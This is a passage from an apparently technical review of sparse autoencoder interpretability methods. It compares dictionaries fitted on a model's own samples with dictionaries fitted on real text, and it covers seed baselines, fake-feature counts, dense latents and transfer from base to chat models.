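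Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in parallel with a penalty for learning different latents. They first tested the reasoning behind this penalty on SAEs trained independently on artificial data with known features. The more similar a latent was to its partner in another SAE, the more similar it tended to be to a true feature (correlation 0.625). But a small cluster of latents agreed closely across SAEs without resembling any true feature. Agreement between dictionaries is therefore good evidence that a latent is real, but not proof. SAEs trained with the penalty can't serve as a seed baseline, because they were trained to agree.

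A flawed baseline can make dictionaries look more stable than they are. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported much more stable dictionaries for vision models, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traced the gain to the initial decoder vectors, which were identical in every run. The advantage disappeared when those vectors varied between runs.

Starting from the same seed could also inflate matches between dictionaries fitted on sampled and real text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that decoder vectors often stay close to where they started. If two vectors start out identical and drift in unrelated directions until each has a cosine of 0.9 with the starting point, their cosine with each other is about 0.9² = 0.81. They would count as shared even if neither had learned anything. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from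 the same seed, so matches among them may be inflated.

The order of the text also matters. Most seed comparisons show both SAEs the same text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes the latents easier to match. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared two SAEs that started from identical weights and differed only in data order. By the end of training, only 30% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 20% for different seeds. Since sampled and real text cannot share an order, the fairest baseline is a pair of dictionaries with different initial weights, fitted on different documents from the same corpus.

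### Dividing by the baseline

The match between the sampled-text and real-text dictionaries can then be divided by the match between two runs on the same text:

$$\text{adjusted match}=\frac{\text{SFR}(\text{samples},\ \text{real})}{\text{SFR}(\text{real},\ \text{real with new seed})}$$

Suppose the first figure is 24% and the second is 30%. The adjusted match is 24/30, or 80%, so changing the text lost a fifth of the matches that a new seed would have kept.

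Even when both dictionaries are fitted on the same text, 70% of latents have no partner, and the ratio doesn't measure what those latents represent. A ratio of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the two dictionaries share 80% of the model's features. It also doesn't show that model-written text caused the shortfall. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, the match between two real corpora, the Pile and RedPajama, was only 35% to 53% of the match between seeds, so 80% would be a good result.

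Noise in either figure affects the ratio. If the seed match varies from 27% to 33% between pairs, a raw match of 24% gives an adjusted match ranging from 89% down to 73%. The ratio also depends on which text supplies the baseline. Cho and colleagues found that, for most of their models, dictionaries fitted on samples were less stable than those fitted on web text. If two seeds on the samples shared only 25%, the same 24% would be 96% of that baseline, and the low raw match would mostly reflect a less reproducible sampled-text dictionary. Reporting both baselines lets readers check for this.

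Identifying which latents were lost is even more useful. For example, a real-text dictionary might have 10,000 latents, of which 3,000 reappear in a second real-text run and 2,400 have a partner in the sampled-text dictionary. If 2,200 latents are in both groups, 73% of the reproducible latents survived the change of text. The other 800 reproducible latents are the best candidates for features that the sampled-text dictionary failed to learn. A second sampled-text run would show which of them are missing only by chance.

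Researchers who can do only one real-text run can still estimate which latents are reproducible. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single SAE. It ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The most informative statistic was how close a latent's decoder vector lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

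### Pairing by activation

Decoder vectors describe what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not when it fires. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular ones and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. A second comparison therefore runs both dictionaries on the same held-out real text and correlates their latents token by token:

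$$r_{ij}=\frac{\text{cov}(f_i,\,f'_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the values of the two latents, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma'_j$ are their standard deviations. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each have about a billion possible pairs, but only pairs in which both latents are active on the same token add to the sum of products. With 64 active latents in each dictionary, each token requires 4,096 products.

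When dictionaries differ only in their random seed, the two comparisons agree well. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between stable latents and the partners matched to them by direction, and at most 0.03 between those latents and their second-best matches. There is less reason to expect this agreement when the dictionaries are fitted on different text. An encoder fitted on a model's samples only had to tell features apart in the contexts that the model writes about, so its latents may fire too often or too rarely in other contexts.

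A pair of latents with a high cosine and a low correlation may be a case of absorption. If the cosine is low but the correlation is high, the two latents may represent different things that usually occur together, such as legal vocabulary and a formal tone.

Activation also limits how similar two latents' effects can be. If the rest of the model is roughly linear, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

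$$\text{similarity of effects}=\rho_{ij}\times\cos(Jd_i,\,Jd'_j)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ measures how much the latents fire together and *J* is the matrix that carries a change in the activation through to the output. Since a cosine is at most 1, latents that seldom fire together cannot have similar effects overall. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing effects directly, and reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test as well as how many have a high cosine. In an image model called DINOv2, the share that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

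Running both dictionaries on real text also produces two useful lists. The first contains the sampled-text latents that never fire on real text, sorted by how often they fire on the samples. Latents for repetitive loops or stock phrases should appear near the top. Some latents may fail to fire for a less interesting reason, such as a threshold that suits sampled text but is slightly too high for real text. Checking their values before the threshold is applied will usually show whether this is the cause.

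The second list contains the real-text latents that match no sampled-text latent by direction or activation. It is sorted by how often they fire on the real corpus, so the most common features that the sampled-text dictionary seems to lack come first. Latents that also have no match in a second real-text run should go at the bottom, because their absence from the sampled-text dictionary may be due to the random seed.

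Dictionaries normally have many weak latents that don't match. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in seed, ranking latents by energy, their average squared activation. The weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch, while the strongest, which held half the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. An unmatched latent that is frequent and strongly active is therefore stronger evidence of a meaningful difference between dictionaries than hundreds of unmatched rare ones.

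Both lists take a lot of text to compile. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times. By that standard, judging a latent that fires once per million tokens takes about 100 million tokens of real text.

### When one latent becomes several

Feature splitting makes one-to-one matching too pessimistic. If a real-text latent for questions corresponds to three narrower latents in the sampled-text dictionary, at least two of the three will have no proper partner. All three may fail. Suppose each narrow decoder vector is the direction for questions plus a perpendicular component *t* times as long. Its cosine with the broad latent is

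$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

which falls below 0.7 once *t* exceeds 1.02. If each narrow latent covers a third of the broad one's energy, the similarity of their activation patterns is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. By either measure the feature looks missing, although the dictionary represents it in full.

One remedy is to predict the unmatched latent's activation from a few latents in the other dictionary. If three of them together predict it well, the feature has split. The number of latents used has to stay small, since a weighted sum of thousands could predict almost anything.

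Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a more systematic method. It distributes each latent's energy among the latents of the other dictionary so that as much as possible goes to similar ones, and no latent receives more than its own share. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, 99% of the energy of one latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a single latent in another run. This filled only 55% of the second latent's share, which suggests that the first latent covers part of what the second does. A shared feature ratio would record the pair as either a match or a miss.

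Two dictionaries sometimes cover the same region of activation space even though no small group of latents in one corresponds to a small group in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that almost never reappear individually span much the same subspace in every run. Comparing subspaces would show whether the unmatched latents of a real-text dictionary point in directions that the sampled-text dictionary also covers. This comparison needs a random baseline, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal.

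### A randomised model as a control

A match between dictionaries can also reflect the text more than the model. Common words and punctuation appear in both corpora, and even an untrained network gives each token its own pattern of activation. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomised Pythia models and found latents about as easy to explain as those from trained models. They recommend including a randomised model as a routine control. The gap in scores between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew, so the control matters most for larger models.

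To apply this to sampled text, a researcher would first generate the samples with the trained model, because a randomised one would produce gibberish. They would then run the samples and the real corpus through a copy of the model with randomised weights, fit dictionaries of the same design, and recompute every score. A score that is about as high for the randomised copy as for the trained model is little evidence of what the trained model has learned. Heap and colleagues randomised their models in several ways, including one that kept the trained token embeddings. That version is useful here because it shows how much of a match comes from the vocabulary alone.

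Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a randomised one better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though many explanations still scored well. The adjusted match divides by this share, so its denominator would be close to zero for the randomised model. For that model, the raw match between the sampled-text and real-text dictionaries is the figure to compare.

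The partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* can serve as a second control. Their latents scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for latents from fully trained dictionaries.

It also helps to count how many different tokens activate each shared latent, as Heap and colleagues did for their SAEs. Two dictionaries could match well only because both have latents for "the", commas and other common tokens, even if almost none of their more abstract latents match.

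## What dictionaries fitted on a model's own samples have shown

Few researchers have fitted dictionaries on a model's own text and reported the results. In the main experiment, FaithfulSAE, Cho and colleagues fitted SAEs on text that base models wrote without a prompt and compared them with SAEs fitted on web text and instruction data. Google's Gemma Scope 2 includes chat-model dictionaries fitted partly on the models' own replies, but its technical paper doesn't compare them with dictionaries fitted on other text. Neither project matched latents between a dictionary fitted on sampled text and one fitted on real text.

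### The FaithfulSAE experiments

Cho and colleagues presented FaithfulSAE in July 2025 at the student research workshop of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They suspected that SAEs are unreliable because researchers fit them on text that was missing from the model's pretraining data or is too complex for the model. If so, SAEs fitted on the model's own text should agree more across random seeds and contain fewer spurious latents.

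All the SAEs were TopK SAEs, each trained with two seeds on a single layer, usually about three quarters of the way through the model. Widths ranged from 12,288 latents for GPT-2 small to 18,432 for Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, with 48 to 80 latents active per token.

These dictionaries are narrow. LLaMA 3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and its SAEs have only four times as many latents. Because common features get latents first, a narrow dictionary contains mostly common features, which are likely to be common in both sampled and real text. Wider dictionaries fitted on the two kinds of text might differ more.

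### Agreement between seeds

Cho and colleagues used instruction data as an example of text foreign to a base model. They took two Pythia models with no instruction training and fitted SAEs for them on three instruction datasets and on samples from each model. The table gives the shared feature ratio between the two seeds at a threshold of 0.7.

| Fitting text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
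| The model's own samples | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| The other Pythia model's samples | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

For Pythia 2.8B, the model's own samples did clearly better than everything else, with about 1,040 more shared latents than Alpaca out of 15,360. For Pythia 1.4B, they led Alpaca by only 10 latents out of 14,336, effectively a tie. Each figure comes from one pair of runs, so we can't tell how much it would vary with other seeds.

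Cho and colleagues conclude that SAEs are less stable when the text they are trained on is more foreign to the model. The results for the other Pythia model's samples don't fit this well. Both Pythia models had the same training data, so each model's samples should be less foreign to the other than instruction data is. But for Pythia 1.4B, SAEs trained on the other model's samples were less stable than those trained on Alpaca and Open-Instruct, and for Pythia 2.8B they were only slightly more stable. Something besides how foreign the text is must also affect stability.

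Web text is a more realistic alternative for a base model, and here the samples mostly did worse:

| Model | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

In Cho and colleagues' table, GPT-2's samples have slightly higher agreement than FineWeb, although the paper says that the samples had lower agreement for all models. Most of the gaps are small. The largest is for LLaMA 3.2-3B, where the SAEs fitted on samples shared about 18% fewer latents than those fitted on either web corpus.

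Their explanation is that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models know, and that Gemma and LLaMA were pretrained partly on web text. That would explain a tie, but not why web text did better. They also point to the narrow range of first tokens in the samples and suggest generating larger datasets. The first tokens are probably not the main cause. Gemma's samples had by far the worst first-token statistics, yet the SAEs trained on them came within 0.1 points of those trained on the Pile, while LLaMA 3.2-3B had much better statistics and the largest gap.

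Short training may also have affected these comparisons. Lim and colleagues found that seed agreement rises steeply with longer training. After only about 100 million tokens, many of these latents may not have converged. The learning rate for LLaMA 3.1-8B was less than a third of that for LLaMA 3.2-1B, which may help explain why agreement fell from 58% on the 1B model to 11% on the 8B model. Differences between fitting texts could partly reflect how quickly an SAE converges on each text, and might shrink or reverse with longer training.

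Even a reliable lead in seed agreement would not show that a dictionary has the features of the real corpus. Suppose two dictionaries have 10,000 latents each. In the one fitted on the model's own samples, 6,000 latents recur with a new seed, but only 3,500 of those represent features of real text. In the one fitted on web text, 5,000 recur, and 4,500 of those represent features of real text. The dictionary fitted on samples has higher seed agreement, 60% against 50%, but fewer of the features of real text.

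### Reconstruction

Cho and colleagues' results show that SAEs that are more stable across seeds can still give worse reconstructions. They tested the five models from the web comparison on the five corpora described earlier. The FineWeb SAEs were more stable than those fitted on samples for most models, but replacing activations with the FineWeb SAEs' reconstructions increased the model's loss considerably more. The SAEs fitted on samples also performed more consistently across the five corpora.

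SAEs fitted on the Pile reconstructed activations about as well as those fitted on samples, so the comparison shows a weakness of FineWeb more than a strength of sampled text. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that fitting a narrow dictionary on samples worsens average reconstruction only slightly, though it may worsen reconstruction more on rare contexts.

Cho and colleagues' comparison of seed agreement on web text covers these five models but leaves out Pythia, the only family in the study with a public pretraining corpus (the Pile). Comparing SAEs fitted on Pythia's samples with SAEs fitted on the Pile would directly test whether samples can replace pretraining text. The study does report probing and "fake feature" results for such SAEs.

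### Probing

For the probing test, Cho and colleagues ran labelled texts through each model, replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, averaged these over all the tokens in each text and trained a logistic regression classifier on the averages. The classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a Yelp review is positive. SAEs fitted on samples gave the most accurate classifier in 12 of the 18 combinations of task and model.

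The margins were small. When the samples won, their median lead over the better web corpus was 0.4 percentage points, and their largest was 2.0. Their largest loss was 6.7 points, for Gemma on SST-2. Averaging Cho and colleagues' accuracies over the six models gives almost identical totals:

| Task | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| CoLA | 72.0% | 71.1% | 70.2% |
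| Yelp | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| All three | 81.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Half of the 12 first places were on CoLA, where the samples came first for every model. But about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that always answered "acceptable" would do almost as well as these classifiers did. On the other two tasks, the samples came first in 6 of 12 cases, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

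Cho and colleagues suggest that SAEs fitted on samples reflect the model's state more accurately, with less noise from reconstruction. Their table has no accuracies for the original activations, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each SAE lost. The test also can't distinguish good latents from bad ones, because a classifier trained on the whole reconstruction can succeed even if the relevant information is spread over many latents, as Gupte and colleagues found in Pythia.

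### Fake features

Cho and colleagues also tried to count latents that don't correspond to anything in the model. They fed each model random sequences of tokens and called a latent a "fake feature" if it was active more than 10% of the time. If $p_i$ is the share of random inputs on which latent *i* fires and *N* is the number of latents, the fake feature ratio is

$$\text{FFR}=\frac{|\{i : p_i>0.1\}|}{N}$$

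The ratio was lower for SAEs fitted on samples in five of seven models. It was below 0.6% everywhere, so the differences are easier to judge as numbers of latents. Multiplying the published ratios, which are averages over seeds, by the dictionary widths gives:

| Model | Latents in total | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 18,432 | 100 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
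| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 18,432 | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 16,384 | 68 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67 |

The reduction is 15 to 22 latents for the two larger LLaMA models. For GPT-2, the difference from the Pile is half a latent. Cho and colleagues attribute the Pythia exception to its training on the Pile, which overlaps closely with the web text in the comparison. If they are right, a model's own samples have no advantage over text that resembles its pretraining data, though the samples may still be better than a poorly matched web corpus.

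A TopK SAE activates about K latents on any input, including random tokens, so

$$\sum_i p_i \approx K$$

A lower fake feature ratio therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary responds less to random text. The SAEs for LLaMA 3.1-8B activate about 80 latents per token. If one of these SAEs spread this activity evenly over 8,000 latents, each would fire on 1% of random tokens, and the ratio would be zero even though half of the dictionary responds to random text.

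The ratio can also penalise a dictionary for a useful latent. Web text contains garbled passages, such as badly scanned pages, and an SAE fitted on it might learn a latent for them. That latent would correctly fire on many random tokens, so the test would count it as fake. An SAE fitted on cleaner samples might lack this latent and score better, even though it misses a feature of the real corpus.

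The threshold also complicates comparisons between models. Cho and colleagues found more fake features in larger models of the same family and took this as a sign that larger models are harder to interpret. But K also rose from 48 to 80 across the LLaMA models, which makes it easier for latents to pass 10%.

### Are latents that fire often real?

The fake feature ratio is based on the assumption that a latent which fires very often is suspect. Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on more than about 10% of tokens, and they disagree about whether dense latents are a fault of training.

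Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the activations, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions that an SAE's dense latents cover from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have the same effect, and training for longer did not make dense latents go away. So the activations themselves contain directions that are in use much of the time.

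Sun and colleagues identified what some of these latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing its direction reduced that uncertainty. In layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents make the model more or less likely to produce tokens that begin with a particular letter.

Several of these latents would probably count as fake on random tokens, because even meaningless text has positions and should make a model's predictions very uncertain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes dense position latents in the same layer of GPT-2 small that Cho and colleagues used. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE examined. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier. A third latent,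 also found in every SAE, responded to the first position. If these three behave similarly on random tokens, they could account for about 3 of the 14 "fake" features in GPT-2's sampled-text SAEs.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposing pairs. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. Dorrell solved this case exactly for one-dimensional activations. The best SAE uses one latent if the activation is usually zero and two opposing latents if it is usually nonzero. The two latents divide the tokens between them, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that dense latents never fire more than half the time. A count of fake features could therefore include the same direction twice.

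*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had suggested that opposing pairs of latents were a failure of optimisation, partly because the less active one in each pair looked uninterpretable. Dorrell's result shows that such a pair can be optimal, but doesn't prove that every pair in a real SAE is.

Some dense latents pose a different problem for anyone who interprets a dictionary on sampled text, because their apparent meaning changes from one document to another. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12 that seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They strengthened each latent while the model wrote a continuation, then asked another language model which latent's examples the result resembled. Its answer was uncertain only 4% of the time when the examples came from the same document,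 but 71% of the time when they came from other documents. A name based on a few sampled texts would fail for such a latent on real text, and probably on other samples too.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features, and that others may jointly cover the right directions without any one of them matching a feature. So frequent firing is weak evidence for or against a latent matching a feature. It would help to remove each suspect latent's direction and measure how much the model's predictions on real text change. If they change little, the model probably doesn't rely much on that direction.

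StefanHex proposes a stricter test, in which a judge tries to pick out five real SAE latents mixed with five invented ones that have similar properties. The judge could examine the model's weights and a single prompt, but not the dataset. If a latent is a unit of the model's computation, the weights should be adapted to its direction, as they are in toy models of superposition. This test is closer to what "fake" should mean than a count of activations on random tokens.

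McDougall and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach to dense latents, adding a penalty for frequent firing when they trained Gemma Scope 2. In a test on 50,000 sequences, they found no latents that fired more than 10% of the time, and rarer latents were slightly easier to explain. Sun and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this penalty because it suppresses latents for information that the model uses constantly. An SAE still has to reconstruct the directions that carry this information, so the penalty may divide them among several latents that fire less often. The penalty also makes the fake feature ratio less useful for comparing the texts that dictionaries are fitted on, since it could keep the ratio low for any of them.

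### What the released dictionaries could show

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test chat or reasoning models, check whether individual latents were interpretable, or examine the fake features they counted. They add that the shared feature ratio may not capture the complexity of the features. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

The SAEs and sampled datasets are public, so other researchers could match the latents without training anything. For LLaMA 3.2-1B, they could compute the match rate between an SAE fitted on samples and one fitted on the Pile with a different seed, then divide it by 57.8%, the match rate between the two Pile seeds. They could also use the FineWeb SAEs to compare SAEs fitted on two real corpora.

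GPT-2 small would be the most informative model for testing whether features recur when SAEs are fitted on different text. Cho and colleagues also list SAEs for it fitted on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. LLaMA 3.1-8B would be the least informative, because only about 1,750 of its SAEs' 16,384 latents recur even between two runs on the Pile. Testing it would first require SAEs trained for longer.

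### Gemma Scope 2

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 base and chat models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues made each chat version by continuing to train the base dictionary on conversations. The users' prompts came from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Gemma wrote the replies, so the text was only partly the model's own.

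McDougall and colleagues chose this approach because earlier work had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, which they cite, found that a base SAE preserved the predictions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model nearly as well as an SAE fitted on that model, though with more latents active. An older Gemma model was an exception. That test used the Pile, so it doesn't show how well base dictionaries handle a chat model's own replies. McDougall and colleagues also report that starting from the base dictionary made training converge faster, kept sparsity stable and made the two versions directly comparable.

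Starting from a base dictionary also protects features that are missing from the rollouts. If $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent *i* and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to that direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2=-2\,f_i(x)\,(x-\hat{x})$$

This is zero whenever the latent is inactive, so a latent for badly scanned tables that never fires on the conversations will keep its direction. An SAE trained from scratch on the conversations would have no examples to learn it from. Latents that do fire can still drift towards what they mean in chat.

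No published test measures how much the rollouts improved the chat dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues use pretraining text for their evaluations unless they say otherwise. One of their results uses a chat model, Gemma 3 1B, but it compares two kinds of transcoder on a single prompt. They do not compare the base and chat versions of a dictionary on conversations or pretraining text.

Outside researchers could make this comparison. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, the release for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, includes SAEs at four depths, with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents. Each chat dictionary started from a base one, so latent 500 in one should correspond to latent 500 in the other without a matching algorithm. Some configurations also include dictionaries trained with extra random seeds, which would provide a baseline for the usual matching.

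However, a high similarity between corresponding latents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the base model's features also suit conversations, or that training was too brief or gentle to change the latents. Continued training barely changed the latents in the textbook experiments described earlier. A more informative test would be to look for latents that changed a lot and check whether they represent something specific to chat, such as refusals.

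The two versions also differ in both the model and the text. To isolate the effect of the rollouts, a researcher could continue training the same base dictionary on web text run through the chat model, then score it and Google's chat version on held-out conversations and web documents. The comparison would show whether the rollouts improved or worsened the dictionary on each kind of text.

### Other dictionaries for chat models and rollouts

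*Breaking the Block*, an ICML 2026 paper, gives further results for FAST, the method described earlier that avoids cutting conversations into blocks. On the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of the features from FAST were high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two baselines. This supports fitting chat dictionaries on text in the format the model normally sees, but it doesn't show whether the replies should come from the model itself.

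*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) used an SAE to study which of a model's answers help or harm its reinforcement learning. The researchers represented each response from Qwen 2.5 3B as a single vector and fitted a small SAE on these vectors, so its latents describe whole responses rather than tokens. They also added the negative of every vector to the fitting data to encourage symmetrical features. The SAE was meant to explain only those responses, so it did not need to work on other text. A dictionary fitted on rollouts is easiest to justify for questions like this, about what the model writes rather than how it processes other people's text.

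## When the deployed model is a fine-tuned version

Researchers often fit a dictionary on a base model and then use it on the chat model, which is the version most people talk to. Fine-tuning has changed the model's weights, and the model now processes conversations instead of web pages. If the dictionary works badly, the remedy depends on which change is responsible. Researchers would need to fit the dictionary on different text if the change of text is the cause, or on activations from the chat model if the change of weights is.

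### Separating the two changes

A base model can process a conversation that it would never write, so researchers can change the text while keeping the weights fixed. Let *E*(model, text) be a base dictionary's FVU on a given model and kind of text. Then

$$E(\text{chat},\text{chats})-E(\text{base},\text{web})=\underbrace{E(\text{base},\text{chats})-E(\text{base},\text{web})}_{\text{change of text}}+\underbrace{E(\text{chat},\text{chats})-E(\text{base},\text{chats})}_{\text{change of weights}}$$

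Suppose the dictionary's FVU is 0.20 on the base model with web text, 0.25 on the base model with chats, and 0.28 on the chat model with chats. The new text then accounts for 0.05 of the increase and the new weights for 0.03.

How the increase in FVU divides between the weights and the text can depend on which is changed first. If the FVU is 0.21 for the chat model on web text, changing the weights first adds only 0.01, and then changing the text adds 0.07. In that case fine-tuning mostly altered how the model processes conversations, and a test on web text alone would miss it, so all four combinations of model and text are worth running.

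As in the earlier comparison grid, researchers also need a dictionary fitted on the chat model processing chats, to show how well any dictionary could do there. If the original dictionary was fitted on the base model's own samples, they also need to score it on held-out samples, to measure the effect of moving from sampled text to web text separately. No published study of base-to-chat transfer seems to have started from such a dictionary.

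### Early results on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

The first evidence came in July 2024 from Kissane and colleagues. For three pairs of base and chat models, they fitted an SAE to a middle layer of each model using text from the Pile, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. The table, which excludes a few tokens with extreme activations, shows how the two Mistral SAEs performed on the chat model, Mistral-7B Instruct.

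| Text | SAE fitted on | L0 | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Base model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| The Pile | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| The chat model's replies | Base model | 190 | 49.7% | 0.33 |
| The chat model's replies | Chat model | 168 | 54.4% | 0.30 |

On the Pile, the base SAE explained 8 percentage points less of the variance than the chat SAE but preserved the model's predictions nearly as well. On the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base SAE again explained less variance (59.2% against 76.1%), but it increased the loss by 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat SAE. Whether an SAE appears to transfer can therefore depend on the measure.

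The replies in the table are the chat model's own rollouts, from about 50 instructions. Both SAEs did much worse on them than on the Pile. The chat SAE's explained variance was 15 points lower on the rollouts than on the Pile, while replacing it with the base SAE lowered explained variance by only 5 to 8 points. For this model, the text seems to have mattered more than the weights. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fitting on some conversations might help, but they didn't compare against an SAE fitted on conversations, so part of the drop could be because replies are harder for any SAE.

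The sampling method may also have contributed. Kissane and colleagues always took the most probable token, which made the replies so predictable that the model's loss on them was only 0.16. Substituting the chat SAE's reconstruction raised the loss to 0.46, nearly three times as high, but cross-entropy recovered was still 97.7%. Replies sampled at a temperature of 1 would be less predictable, and the SAEs might do better or worse on them.

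For the third pair, the original Gemma 2B and its chat version, transfer failed completely. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss on the Pile from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat SAE raised it to only 3.19. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount, which probably explains the failure.

### A few tokens with enormous activations

The results above exclude tokens whose activations are far larger than the rest, which make up less than 1% of all tokens. In Mistral-7B Instruct, they made up 0.22% of tokens, and almost all were BOS tokens or newlines. In the Qwen chat model, they all fell within the first ten positions of the text.

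An SAE trained on one model in a base and fine-tuned pair reconstructs the activations of extreme tokens very badly when they come from the other model. Including these tokens lowered the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral-7B Instruct from 60.9% to 32.2% and raised its mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. The extreme tokens, about one in 450, therefore produced more than 99% of the squared error. On Qwen, explained variance fell to −160%, so the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation.

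A poor overall score can therefore mean that a dictionary fails on a few tokens and works on the others. Leaving out the extreme tokens shows how well the dictionary works on the rest, but the deployed model still computes with the excluded tokens. Some of them may also matter for chat behaviour, since chat formats put special markers and newlines between turns. It is safest to report scores with and without these tokens, and to list the tokens.

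Dropping the first token does not always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. They instead subtract that direction from the activations before fitting the SAE and add it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, the resulting SAEs damaged the models' predictions up to 44% less. To use this method on a chat model, researchers would probably need to recompute the direction from that model's activations.

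Kissane and colleagues instead continued training the base Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of the Pile, using the chat model's activations. With the extreme tokens included, the updated SAE explained 65.4% of the variance and increased the loss by 0.11. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explained 69.4% and increased the loss by 0.08, though with more latents active. So a brief update recovered nearly all the lost performance, which supports the approach Google later used for Gemma Scope 2. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

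### Transfer depends on the fine-tuning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues took public SAEs trained on the base models and tested them on Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python code. They also measured the cosine similarity between the activations of each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same tokens.

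| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Increase in loss, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Increase in loss, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The Mistral SAE transferred well, but the Gemma SAE did not. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, for which transfer had already failed. Still, about 10% of the ordinary Gemma latents had activity correlated above 0.8 between the two models. Some latents can still fire in the right places when the dictionary as a whole fails, although Kutsyk and colleagues warn that this could be noise.

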